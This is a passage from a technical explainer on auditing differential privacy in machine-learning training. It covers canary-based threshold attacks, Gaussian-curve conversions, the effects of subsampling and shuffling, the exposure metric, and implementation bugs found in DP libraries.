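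The black-box experiments of Steinke and colleagues showed an early sign of this, as their lower bound did not rise steadily with the number of canaries. Sampling error was large when there were few canaries, and the model probably lacked the capacity to memorise them all when there were many.

Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability without Interference*, measure interference directly. They compute how much one canary's score rises when it is added to the training data, and repeat this with different random subsets of the other canaries. Without interference, the rise would be the same for every subset. Their measure is the variance of the rise divided by the square of its average over the canaries.

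They then design canaries to reduce interference. They first pick training images that strongly affect their own scores and only weakly affect each other's. Then they adjust the images by gradient descent, with a penalty that pushes the model's internal representations of different canaries to be orthogonal. They tested this on a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 without differential privacy, using 1,000 canaries. The penalty cut interference about tenfold and raised the true positive rate at a 5% false positive rate from 11% to 31%. The threshold rule stayed the same, so the improvement came entirely from the canaries. Randomly chosen images gave 5%, no better than guessing, and images with wrong labels gave 22%.

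A multi-run audit of the same kind of model, with one optimised canary and 1,288 training runs, reached 72%. This rate isn't directly comparable to the one-run audit's, which is measured over canaries rather than training runs. The multi-run audit took about 170 hours on a GPU, including designing the canary, and the one-run audit took 1.3 hours.

The signal was much weaker when Dagréou and colleagues trained with DP-SGD at ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Their canaries gave a true positive rate of 9.4% at a false positive rate of 5%. With the bound of Mahloujifar and colleagues, the average lower bound on ε was 0.98 for these canaries, 0.45 for mislabelled images and 0.21 for random ones. At ε = 1, no kind of canary gave an average lower bound above 0.13.

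Nearly all of the gap between the measured bound of 0.98 and ε = 10 comes from the attack's weak signal rather than from the statistical method. On a Gaussian curve, the attack's true positive rate of 9.4% at a false positive rate of 5% corresponds to μ ≈ 0.33, or ε ≈ 1.25 at δ = 10⁻⁵, so removing all sampling error would raise the bound only from about 1 to 1.25. An optimal attack on Gaussian noise with ε = 10 would detect 64% of canaries at the same false positive rate. It is unclear, though, how much of the leak a black-box attacker could ever see. The choice of bound matters much more in the white-box audits, where each gradient canary has its own coordinate and hardly affects the others. At ε = 8, testing the whole curve instead of one pair of error rates raised the corrected bound from 3.09 to 4.39.

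## What happens with the subsampled Gaussian mechanism?

DP-SGD draws its batches at random, so a training step uses any given record only with probability q. The canary has no effect on steps whose batch omits it, so the trade-off curve of a single step is not Gaussian. Nasr and colleagues illustrated this with a small example in 2023, and Koskela and Mohammadi later reused the example to test their own method.

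### A canary that usually leaves no trace

Suppose the canary's clipped gradient has length 1 and the score is the component of the noisy sum along that gradient. Without the canary, the score follows N(0, σ²). With the canary, it follows N(1, σ²) with probability q and N(0, σ²) otherwise. The example uses q = 0.25 and σ = 0.3.

In three observations out of four, the canary leaves no trace. In the fourth it is plain, because the score is close to 1 and noise alone rarely exceeds 0.6. For a threshold t, the error rates are

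FPR = 1 − Φ(t/σ) and FNR = q · Φ((t − 1)/σ) + (1 − q) · Φ(t/σ),

and the trade-off curve is

β = (1 − q)(1 − α) + q · G(α),

where G is the Gaussian curve for μ = 1/σ = 3.33. This curve is lopsided. An attacker who accepts a 1% false positive rate detects 22% of canaries. An attacker who accepts a 1% miss rate can clear only 1.3% of the observations without the canary, because a score near zero is almost as likely with the canary as without it.

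The likelihood ratio at a score x is

0.75 + 0.25 · e^((x − 0.5)/0.09).

The likelihood ratio always rises with x, so the best possible attack at any false positive rate uses a single cut-off on x. The ratio never falls below 0.75, so the true-negative bound can't exceed ln(1/0.75) ≈ 0.29 at a small δ, and only high scores can provide evidence of a large ε. The table uses exact error rates and δ = 10⁻⁵.

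| Threshold | False positive rate | True positive rate | μ | ε converted from μ | Direct bound on ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 62.5% | 0.32 | 1.2 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 4.8% | 27.4% | 1.07 | 4.7 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 0.043% | 12.5% | 2.18 | 11.2 | 5.7 |
| 1.5 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.2% | 2.74 | 14.8 | 10.6 |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.011% | 2.97 | 16.4 | 15.8 |
| 2.12 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.0022% | 3.00 | 16.7 | 16.7 |

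The true ε is 16.7, and the direct bound reaches it only at a threshold of about 2.12. False positives at that threshold occur about once in 1.4 trillion observations, too rarely for any feasible audit to measure. With 100,000 observations per side and a well-chosen threshold fixed in advance, the Clopper–Pearson limits support a μ of about 2.2, which converts to an ε of about 11, compared with just under 7 from the direct formula.

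A threshold of 0.5 lies halfway between the two means and has the largest advantage, but its direct bound is about a tenth of the true ε. Converting through μ raises the bound to 4.7, which is still valid but less than a third of the true value.

At least the auditor can notice that something is wrong. With 1,000 observations per side, the estimates of μ at thresholds 0 and 0.5 have standard errors below 0.09, and the difference between them is 0.75. Comparing thresholds shows that the curve isn't Gaussian, but it doesn't show which curve to use instead. Three mechanisms have curves through exactly the same point at a false positive rate of 4.8%:

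| q | σ | True ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 4.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 7.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 16.7 |

### The gap that Nasr and colleagues observed

Nasr and colleagues collected 10,000 observations from a subsampled Gaussian mechanism with q = 1/4 and plotted the error rates of threshold attacks. They compared these with the curve predicted by a numerical accountant and a Gaussian curve with the same ε at δ = 10⁻⁵. The observed errors were above both predictions, especially at higher false positive rates. Nasr and colleagues suggested that a tight audit might need optimal thresholds and more precise false positive rates.

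Their text gives σ² = 0.3, while Koskela and Mohammadi, who describe their experiment as a replication, use σ = 0.3. With σ² = 0.3, the true ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ would be about 7.0 instead of 16.7. Even then, 10,000 observations would be too few to use the optimal threshold, which would have a false positive rate of about one in 47 million.

Much of the gap at high false positive rates probably comes from the symmetry of the accountant's curve, not the choice of threshold. The curve is computed from (ε, δ) pairs, and it is symmetric because a privacy guarantee covers both orders of the two datasets. For the subsampled mechanism, it consists of the lower parts of the lopsided curve and its mirror image, joined by a straight line. An attack that always takes "canary absent" as its null hypothesis can't reach the mirrored part. The table gives the lowest false negative rates for σ = 0.3.

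| False positive rate | Best attack, canary absent under the null | Symmetric curve | Gaussian curve with the same ε (μ = 3.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.2% | 78.2% | 25.0% |
| 5% | 72.4% | 72.4% | 8.8% |
| 25% | 56.3% | 52.4% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 37.5% | 27.4% | 0.1% |
| 75% | 18.8% | 2.7% | 0.01% |

At a false positive rate of 75%, even the optimal attack misses seven times as many canaries as the symmetric curve predicts. An auditor can close this gap by sweeping the threshold, adding the mirror image of every point and joining the points with straight lines. The Gaussian curve matches the mechanism's ε at δ = 10⁻⁵, but it predicts detection of 75% of canaries at a false positive rate of 1%, whereas the best attack detects 22%.

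### One threshold, two unknown parameters

Koskela and Mohammadi turned this example into a general objection to audits with one threshold. They plotted the estimate of μ against the threshold for 10,000 samples per side, using Clopper–Pearson limits, and showed that it varies. The largest estimates occurred only at very small false positive rates, where the confidence intervals are wide. Even with 100,000 samples, these estimates were not close to the true μ.

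Each threshold still gives a correct point on the curve. The error comes from using the wrong family to fill in the rest, so an obvious fix is to apply the Bayesian method to the curves of the subsampled Gaussian mechanism instead. Koskela and Mohammadi describe two obstacles. These curves have two parameters, q and σ, and one pair of error rates can't determine both, as the three mechanisms above show. The numerical integration is also unreliable.

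To isolate the numerical problem, they gave the auditor the correct q and varied only the candidate σ, with the true σ fixed at 0.3. They drew 100,000 samples from each distribution, approximated the candidate curve with 200 points, and computed the integral with two different routines. For σ = 0.35, both routines correctly accepted the curve as an upper limit on the true one, since more noise gives a higher trade-off curve. For σ = 0.29, they could still find thresholds at which both routines wrongly accepted the curve, even though it lies below the true one. An auditor who relied on this result would report more leakage than the mechanism has.

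### A published value of μ that is too small

Koskela and Mohammadi also computed the exact μ for the pair with q = 0.25 and σ = 0.3, and found about 1/0.404 = 2.48. A direct calculation shows that this value is too small to be a valid guarantee. At a threshold of 1.5, the attack has a false positive rate of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ and detects 1.19% of canaries, which implies a μ of 2.74. Under 2.48-Gaussian differential privacy, no attack with that false positive rate could detect more than 0.58%.

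The implied μ also keeps rising beyond that threshold. A score far out in the tail almost certainly comes from the component centred at 1, and the factor q becomes negligible compared with the growing likelihood ratio. The implied μ therefore tends to 1/σ = 3.33, and no smaller value holds at every false positive rate. Subsampling leaves the mechanism's Gaussian parameter unchanged, although it lowers ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ from 19.1 to 16.7.

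The lower figure probably comes from searching too small a range of ε. The search looked for a point where the privacy profiles of the mechanism and a Gaussian mechanism have the same value and slope. No such point exists at any finite ε, because the Gaussian μ that matches the profile at a given ε keeps rising, from 0.57 at ε = 0 to 2.5 at ε = 7 and 3.0 at ε = 16.7. A search that stopped just below ε = 7 would return about 2.48. The higher true μ strengthens the argument against single thresholds, because it is even further from anything an auditor can measure.

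Converting through μ also carries a risk here. Nasr and colleagues remark in a footnote that approximating a subsampled step by a Gaussian curve is conservative in practice and would be an acceptable way to audit. For this mechanism, the converted ε is a valid lower bound at every threshold an auditor could use. But a μ close to 3.33 would convert to an ε of about 19, which is too high.

### How the histogram estimate does

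Koskela and Mohammadi drew 100,000 samples from each distribution in the example, estimated the trade-off curve with histograms, and compared it with the exact curve from a numerical accountant. The estimate was accurate and required neither q nor σ. Nasr and colleagues had left this problem open.

As with plain Gaussian noise, the histogram's accuracy doesn't extend to ε at δ = 10⁻⁵. Among 100,000 scores without the canary, the largest is typically about 1.28, and about 4,400 of the 100,000 scores with the canary are higher. With narrow bins in this region, the estimated δ never falls much below 0.04, so the histogram gives no finite ε at δ = 10⁻⁵.

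With ten well-placed bins and 95% confidence, the rigorous version, which subtracts an allowance for sampling error, gives a lower bound on ε of only about 2.6. A good threshold and the direct formula give almost 7 on the same number of samples. For this mechanism, the extra bins show the shape of the curve but don't help certify a large ε.

An auditor who knows q can do far better, because the total variation distance then determines σ. It is

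q · (2Φ(1/(2σ)) − 1),

which is 0.2261 here. From a million samples per side and 20 bins, Koskela and Mohammadi estimated 0.2256, which corresponds to σ = 0.302. They report a range for σ of 0.285 to 0.32 with 99.99% confidence, which matches an error of 0.005 in the distance. Their bound on the error applies to each histogram separately, so the allowance for the distance should be 0.01. They also highlight the lower end of the range, although a lower bound on leakage needs the upper end, because more noise means less leakage. With the wider allowance, σ is at most about 0.34, and the auditor can claim an ε of about 14.

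That figure depends on the auditor having the right q. A mechanism with q = 0.5 and σ = 0.83 has the same total variation distance as the example, but its true ε is about 4.5. An auditor who assumed that its q was 0.25 would calculate σ = 0.3 and ε = 16.7. If the sampling rate were twice as high as documented, the auditor would therefore greatly overestimate the leak. The program would still be violating its documentation, but the auditor would have misidentified the reason.

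### Estimating a curve with many components

A full training run mixes many more distributions than a single step. *General-Purpose f-DP Estimation and Auditing in a Black-Box Setting* uses a small version of DP-SGD that has an exact solution. It runs for ten steps, each on a random half of the records, and the attacker sees only the final output.

Without the canary, the output is normally distributed. With it, the output is an even mixture of 1,024 normal distributions, one for each possible set of steps that used the canary. Write I for such a set, μ_I for the shift that it causes and s for the standard deviation of the accumulated noise. The trade-off curve is the average

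β = Σ 2⁻¹⁰ · Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ_I/s),

where the sum runs over all the sets I. The shifts range from 0 to 2.7 standard deviations and average 1.35. Later steps count for more, because each update shrinks the effect of earlier ones. Only one set in 1,024 leaves no trace of the canary, compared with three observations in four in the one-step example, so this curve is much less lopsided.

The density-ratio estimator recovered this curve and also handled a separate subsampling mechanism. The one-step example would be much harder because the likelihood ratio that determines ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ is about 17 million, while the estimator's grid ends at 15 and would cover only scores below 0.86.

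The paper's auditor needed ten times as many samples to refute the false claim about DP-SGD as the one about Gaussian noise. The main reason is the smaller gap between the claimed and true curves, not the mixture. The curves are never more than about 0.10 apart for DP-SGD but differ by up to 0.20 for Gaussian noise, and detecting a smaller gap requires a smaller confidence square, which takes more samples.

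### Subsampling in a one-run audit

Xiang and colleagues tested whether a one-run audit, which scores many canaries from a single output, works with subsampling. In their simulation, each canary has a secret bit, which the mechanism keeps with probability q and otherwise replaces with 0 before adding Gaussian noise. The attack guessed the bits of the fifth of canaries with the most extreme scores. They set δ to 10⁻⁷ so that the δ term in the older bound of Steinke and colleagues would not put that bound at a large disadvantage.

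| q | Canaries | True ε | Bound of Steinke and colleagues | Bound of Xiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 10,000 | 1.88 | 0.52 | 1.74 |
| 0.9 | 1,000,000 | 1.88 | 0.52 | 1.83 |

At q = 0.9, a hundred times as many canaries don't improve the older bound, while the newer bound comes within 3% of the true ε. At q = 0.1, the newer bound reaches 82% of the true ε. Xiang and colleagues think the audit gets harder at low sampling rates because the guesses get worse. This fits the example with q = 0.25, where most scores carry no information about the canary.

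The auditor has to supply the family of curves to test, and for this mechanism the family depends on q, so the result doesn't show that a one-run audit can discover an unknown curve. The true ε values are also consistent with a noise level of σ ≈ 2.5, about eight times the noise in Nasr and colleagues' example, so the relevant likelihood ratios are far smaller.

### Inserting the canary at every step

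The common workaround, which Nasr and colleagues used in most of their white-box experiments, is to put the canary into every step. The scores are then plain Gaussian, and a numerical accountant computes the effect of random batches. Their algorithm allows this because the canary has its own sampling rate, separate from the rate for ordinary examples.

For σ = 0.3, a threshold of 0.5 now gives an error rate of 4.8% on both sides. With 1,000 observations per side, the Clopper–Pearson limits give μ ≥ 3.06, so σ is at most 0.33. Assuming q = 0.25, a privacy accountant then gives ε ≥ 14.7 for one step at δ = 10⁻⁵. The direct formula on subsampled scores can't reach half that ε even with 100,000 observations per side.

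The improvement comes from leaving the sampler out of the experiment. The audit inserts the canary with its own code after the program has drawn its batch, so it measures only the clipping and the noise. It can detect clipping in the wrong place, reused noise or too little noise. Nasr and colleagues warn that the audit would probably miss a biased sampler, even if the auditor composed the bounds over the whole run. For this reason, they audit a single step in their debugging experiments and make no claim about the final ε.

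In the simulation by Xiang and colleagues, a program that documented a sampling rate of 0.1 but used 0.9 would have an ε of 1.88 for one step instead of 0.39. An audit with the canary always present would miss this bug, because it would measure the same noise in both cases and the accountant would apply the documented rate and return 0.39. The audit would also miss a data loader that draws records with unequal probabilities, or one that deals out shuffled batches when the accountant assumes independent draws.

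To test the sampler as well, the auditor has to let it decide when the canary enters a batch. Koskela and Mohammadi did this in a white-box experiment, where canaries entered batches with the same probability as other gradients. They trained 10,000 small networks for 20 steps each on 1,000 MNIST images, with a batch size of 500, σ = 2, and a new random canary gradient at every step. This gave 200,000 scores per side for the histograms. They then composed the estimated privacy losses over several steps without using q or σ, but the result has no confidence interval. The always-inserted canary needs two training runs and gives a confidence level, so it remains the more practical test of clipping and noise. An auditor with access to the code can check the sampler separately by counting how often it selects each record.

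A black-box auditor doesn't have this choice, because the canary goes into the training set and the program selects which batches contain it. Nasr and colleagues therefore kept the sampling in their black-box experiments, where the lower bounds were far below the theoretical ε. They write that it is hard to separate the effect of hiding the intermediate updates from the effect of subsampling on the estimate. Some of the gap may be real privacy from the attacker's limited view, and some may come from fitting an assumed curve to scores that don't follow it.

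## In which other audits did the threshold or the conversion change the result?

### Shuffled batches

The accountant for DP-SGD assumes that each record enters each batch independently. Many developers instead shuffle the dataset once per epoch (one pass through the data), split it into equal batches, and still report the ε for independent draws. Nobody has found a tight ε for shuffling. An audit that inserts the canary into every step can't test this substitution. In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) let the shuffling decide which batch received the canary.

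They compared training on the canary with training on a blank record whose gradient is always zero. In their main set-up, the auditor also plants a gradient pointing the opposite way in every batch that contains neither of these. Let o_t be the component of batch t's update along the canary. It is −1 plus noise for almost every batch. In one batch per epoch it is +1 plus noise if the canary is present, and just noise if it isn't. The attack doesn't know which batch that is, so it thresholds the likelihood ratio of the whole sequence, which for one epoch simplifies to

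Σ e^(2·o_t/σ²) / Σ e^((o_t + ½)/σ²),

where both sums run over the batches. For several epochs, the ratios multiply.

Annamalai and colleagues had to use the direct formula because no trade-off curve for shuffling was known, so their result depended on the threshold. In one experiment, they trained a small image classifier for one epoch in batches of 100, with enough noise for ε = 1 under independent draws. With 10,000 models, the error rates violated ε = 1 only at false positive rates below 5%, so an auditor with a threshold at the median score would have passed the code. With 1,000 models, no threshold showed a violation, although the measured curve was already below the one the accountant predicts for independent draws. That gap shows that the program doesn't sample as the accountant assumes, but it doesn't refute a claim of ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

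The choice of planted gradients mattered even more. The table gives lower bounds, computed from a million observations, for a network trained on Fashion-MNIST in batches of 100.

| Claimed ε | Only the canary's gradient planted | Opposite gradients planted too | Every gradient planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 1 | 3.55 | 4.06 |
| 2 | below 2 | 4.66 | 5.18 |
| 4 | below 4 | 5.78 | 6.43 |

An auditor who plants only the canary's gradient sees no violation at any threshold, although this method gives nearly tight results for independent draws. It leaves out the opposite gradients, which help the attack find the canary's batch. The bounds use the best threshold on the same scores, without a correction, but a search over a million observations can't plausibly raise a bound from 1 to 3.55. With batches of 1,000, the bound for a claimed ε of 1 was only 0.96.

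They also simulated 101 combinations of noise, batches and epochs from two published projects, with the auditor choosing every gradient. About two thirds showed a substantial gap. The largest gap was for a language model with a claimed ε of 3.00 and a lower bound of 12.73.

Some programs form the batches first and then shuffle the batches, so the same records always stay together. At a claimed ε of 0.1, this mistake raised the lower bound from 0.09 to 1.00. The auditor can detect it only by choosing the gradients of the canary's whole batch, so the canary again limits the audit. The mistake is a real risk, since a search of public code for ordinary, non-private training found this order in 290 files and the correct order in about 10,800.

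### Three planted bugs

Nasr and colleagues planted three bugs in DP-SGD code with a claimed ε of 1.27 and audited a single training step, with the canary always in the batch. All the methods used the same kind of canary and score, so the comparison mostly tests the conversion.

In one version, the code clips the average gradient instead of each example's gradient, so a single example with a very large gradient can dominate the update. Every method found a violation, but the best bound without the Gaussian curve was below 10, while the conversion through μ gave more than 35. Reaching a bound of 35 with the direct formula would take about six million billion observations per side, even with a perfect attack. The conversion through μ needs only about 800 per side, with no errors. An auditor who saw only the smaller bound might think the code still offered some protection.

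In another version, the random number generator had only 100 possible seeds, so the program could add only 100 different noise vectors. The official DP-SGD example for JAX, a numerical computing library, once had a similar bug, reusing a seed for different sets of parameters. The direct formula did not detect the 100-seed bug with either Clopper–Pearson limits or the Bayesian method. The conversion through μ detected it, as did the Katz-log interval.

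A likely explanation is that the 100 noise values are unevenly spaced. At some thresholds, the canary pushes more of them past the cut-off than it would with true Gaussian noise, so the estimated μ rises above the claimed one. Finding those thresholds requires a search, so a valid audit for this bug must correct for selection. The score is also weak here, because an attacker who could regenerate the 100 vectors could subtract each one from the output and recognise the canary almost every time. The true ε therefore has no useful limit.

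The third bug was too little noise. The conversion through μ detected it when the true ε was 1.57, but the other methods missed it even at 2.17. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the noise in these two cases was about 17% and 38% below the required level. The direct formula has trouble because, even with exact error rates and a true ε of 2.17, its bound exceeds the claimed 1.27 only at false positive rates below about 1.2%.

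As in their other experiments, Nasr and colleagues didn't correct for their choice of threshold, so the alarms don't have the stated 95% confidence. The conversion would still have an advantage without a threshold search. With a threshold fixed halfway between the two means, it would typically refute the claim at a true ε of 2.17 after about 600 observations per side, while the direct formula would need more than 40,000 even at a well-chosen threshold. At a true ε of 1.57, the conversion needs about 5,000, so the threshold search could have contributed to an alarm from a shorter audit.

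### Clipping without noise, and two sizes of network

Nasr and colleagues also applied the conversion to models trained with clipping but no noise. They trained 1,000 models with a blank or mislabelled canary image and 1,000 without it, and used only the final loss on the canary. The lower bounds on ε were 23.4, 26.8 and 41.0 for clipping bounds of 0.1, 1 and 10. The highest lower bound possible with this number of models was 44.0.

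The direct formula can't give more than 5.6 with 1,000 models per side. A bound of 23.4 corresponds to an attack that errs about 2.6% of the time on each side, after the allowance for sampling error, and for those rates the direct formula gives 3.6. The 23.4 comes from extrapolating along a Gaussian curve, although the training added no Gaussian noise. The conclusion that clipping alone guarantees nothing is still right, because without added noise there is no finite ε to prove. But the three numbers aren't valid lower bounds without the Gaussian assumption, and they are little help in judging how much more private a clipping bound of 0.1 is than one of 10.

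The conversion reversed the ranking of two image classifiers by how much they leak. Earlier research had found that larger models memorise more of their training data, and Nasr and colleagues checked whether this also holds under DP-SGD by auditing a 16-layer and a 40-layer Wide ResNet. The methods without a Gaussian curve suggested that the smaller network leaks more, whereas the conversion through μ showed slightly more leakage from the larger one.

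The conversion made the first ranking unreliable, but the second is not firm evidence about model size either. In a white-box audit with a planted gradient, training adds the same noise to the same canary for both networks, so their scores should be almost equally informative and small differences between lower bounds can come from chance. In the same paper's main results at a theoretical ε of 8, the direct formula with Clopper–Pearson limits gave a higher bound for CIFAR-10 than for shopping records (3.63 against 3.25). Converting through the curve reversed the order (5.80 against 6.40), and replacing the Clopper–Pearson limits with the Bayesian method restored it (7.09 against 6.94).

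### Skewed losses

The Gaussian conversion can also give a weaker result than a method that doesn't assume a fixed shape. Koskela and Mohammadi tested this in a black-box audit of a network with one hidden layer, trained on 1,000 MNIST images. They chose two canary images at random and, for each, collected 10,000 losses from models trained with the canary and 10,000 from models trained without it. They compared a threshold attack, converted through μ, with a ten-bin histogram that included an allowance for sampling error.

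For one canary, the losses were close to normally distributed, with a skewness of about 0.2 and an excess kurtosis of about 0.1 (both are 0 for a normal distribution), and the histogram and the threshold attack gave similar trade-off curves. For the other canary, the values were about 0.7 and 0.8, and the histogram showed clearly more leakage than the threshold attack. The models and the score were of the same kind, so the gap came from combining a single threshold with a Gaussian curve that didn't fit the losses.

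Two canaries are too few to show how often this happens. A Gaussian curve fitted to skewed losses could also overstate ε, as it does for Laplace noise.

### Exposure: a threshold fixed at the median

Researchers who train large language models often measure memorisation with a metric called exposure, which Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2019. They insert random strings (the canaries) into the training text and keep n similar strings out as references. After training, they rank each canary's loss among the losses of the references:

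exposure = log₂ n − log₂(rank).

A canary with a lower loss than every reference has rank 1 and the maximum exposure, log₂ n. A canary in the middle of the references has an exposure of about 1.

Jagielski (2023), in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, shows that the median exposure is the result of a threshold attack. The attack guesses "member" when the loss is below the median loss of the canaries. The true positive rate is then one half by construction, and the false positive rate is the share of references below the same loss, which is 2 to the power of minus the median exposure. For δ = 0, the direct formula becomes

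ε ≥ ln 2 · (median exposure − 1).

If one reference in 32 has a lower loss than the median canary, the median exposure is 5 and the lower bound on ε is 2.77. Each further unit of exposure adds 0.69 to the bound.

Fixing the threshold by a rule avoids the bias of searching for the best one, but a threshold at the median canary gives a weak bound if the model memorises only a few canaries. Suppose there are 1,000 canaries and 10,000 references, and the model memorises 50 of the canaries perfectly and treats the others like references. The median canary is then one the model did not memorise, and 47% of the references have a lower loss. The median exposure is 1.08, which gives a bound of 0.05. A threshold that includes the most exposed quarter of the canaries gives a bound of 0.17. If the auditor decides in advance to use the most exposed 5%, no reference has a lower loss, and the Clopper–Pearson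 limits give a bound of about 4.6.

The average exposure would hint at this leak, because it would be about 2.0 instead of the 1.44 expected by chance. But it has no equally simple conversion into ε, and a reader who doesn't know the chance value could mistake 1.44 for a sign of memorisation. Jagielski recommends comparing exposures with random guessing and, when there are enough canaries, reporting the lower bound on ε at a low false positive rate.

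The threshold is the main weakness of exposure, but the conversion also needs care. The formula needs the usual confidence limits, and the limits in the example treat the losses as independent, although they all come from one model. Researchers who insert each canary several times must also divide the bound by the number of copies.

### Bugs in 12 libraries

The audit of 12 open-source libraries by Cebere and colleagues mostly avoids thresholds. Their tool runs a program on one dataset and records the output of every step that adds noise. It then runs the program on a neighbouring dataset but reuses the recorded outputs. Any remaining difference outside the inputs to the noise steps means that private data has leaked into code that should not depend on it. The tool also checks whether those inputs differ by more than the bound used to set the noise. For noise steps that the auditor doesn't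 trust, a second version samples each step separately and estimates its trade-off curve.

Cebere and colleagues argue that tests on outputs alone need too many samples for complex programs and can't locate a bug. They didn't run such tests, so the last column of the table is an inference from how each bug works.

| Library | Bug | Would a test on outputs alone find it? |
|---|---|---|
| SmartNoise SDK | clips the data, then computes the covariance from the unclipped copy | yes, with an extreme outlier as the canary |
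| Synthcity | sets the noise to zero in some configurations | yes, in those configurations |
| Diffprivlib, linear regression | ignores a feature's upper limit when setting the noise | yes, with a canary at that limit if it is far larger than the lower one |
| Diffprivlib, logistic regression | reads the list of classes from the data | yes, with a canary from a new class and a score that counts classes |
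| dpmm | reads the range of each column from the data | probably, with a canary outside the range and a score that looks for extreme values |
| Private-PGM | assumes that one record changes a selection score by at most 2, when the limit is 4 | hard, because later steps hide the selection |
| MOSTLY AI | uses the privacy budget twice on the same column and counts it once | only with a score that combines both releases |
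| Opacus | uses the exact number of records to scale the updates | only for very small datasets, if at all |
| SmartNoise SQL | overstates the privacy loss | no, because the program leaks less than it reports |

Where a test on outputs would work, success depends mainly on the canary and the score. The loss on an ordinary record could miss the extra class in Diffprivlib at every threshold, while a score that counts classes would detect it without error. If a mechanism claims ε = 1 but behaves like randomised response with ε = 2, the direct formula can typically refute the claim with only about 40 runs per side. It is harder to find a score that reveals the leak this clearly after the rest of the program has processed it.

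The tool still needs good canaries. Cebere and colleagues tried records outside the range of the data and values near the limits of floating-point numbers. They also tried infinities and NaN, the marker for an undefined number. NaN can pass through clipping because most comparisons with it return false. In several libraries, these values either crashed the program or reached the output, where even the simplest score would detect them.

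A violation found this way is a mistake in the code, with no measured lower bound on ε. Cebere and colleagues acknowledge that a program could use private data outside its noise steps without changing the distribution of its outputs. They also stopped at the first bug in each implementation, so the count of 13 violations doesn't measure how buggy the libraries are. The SmartNoise SQL bug, which their summary lists beside the leaks, makes the library report a weaker guarantee than it needs to. The tool found it by comparing its estimate of the privacy loss with the library accountant's much higher figure.
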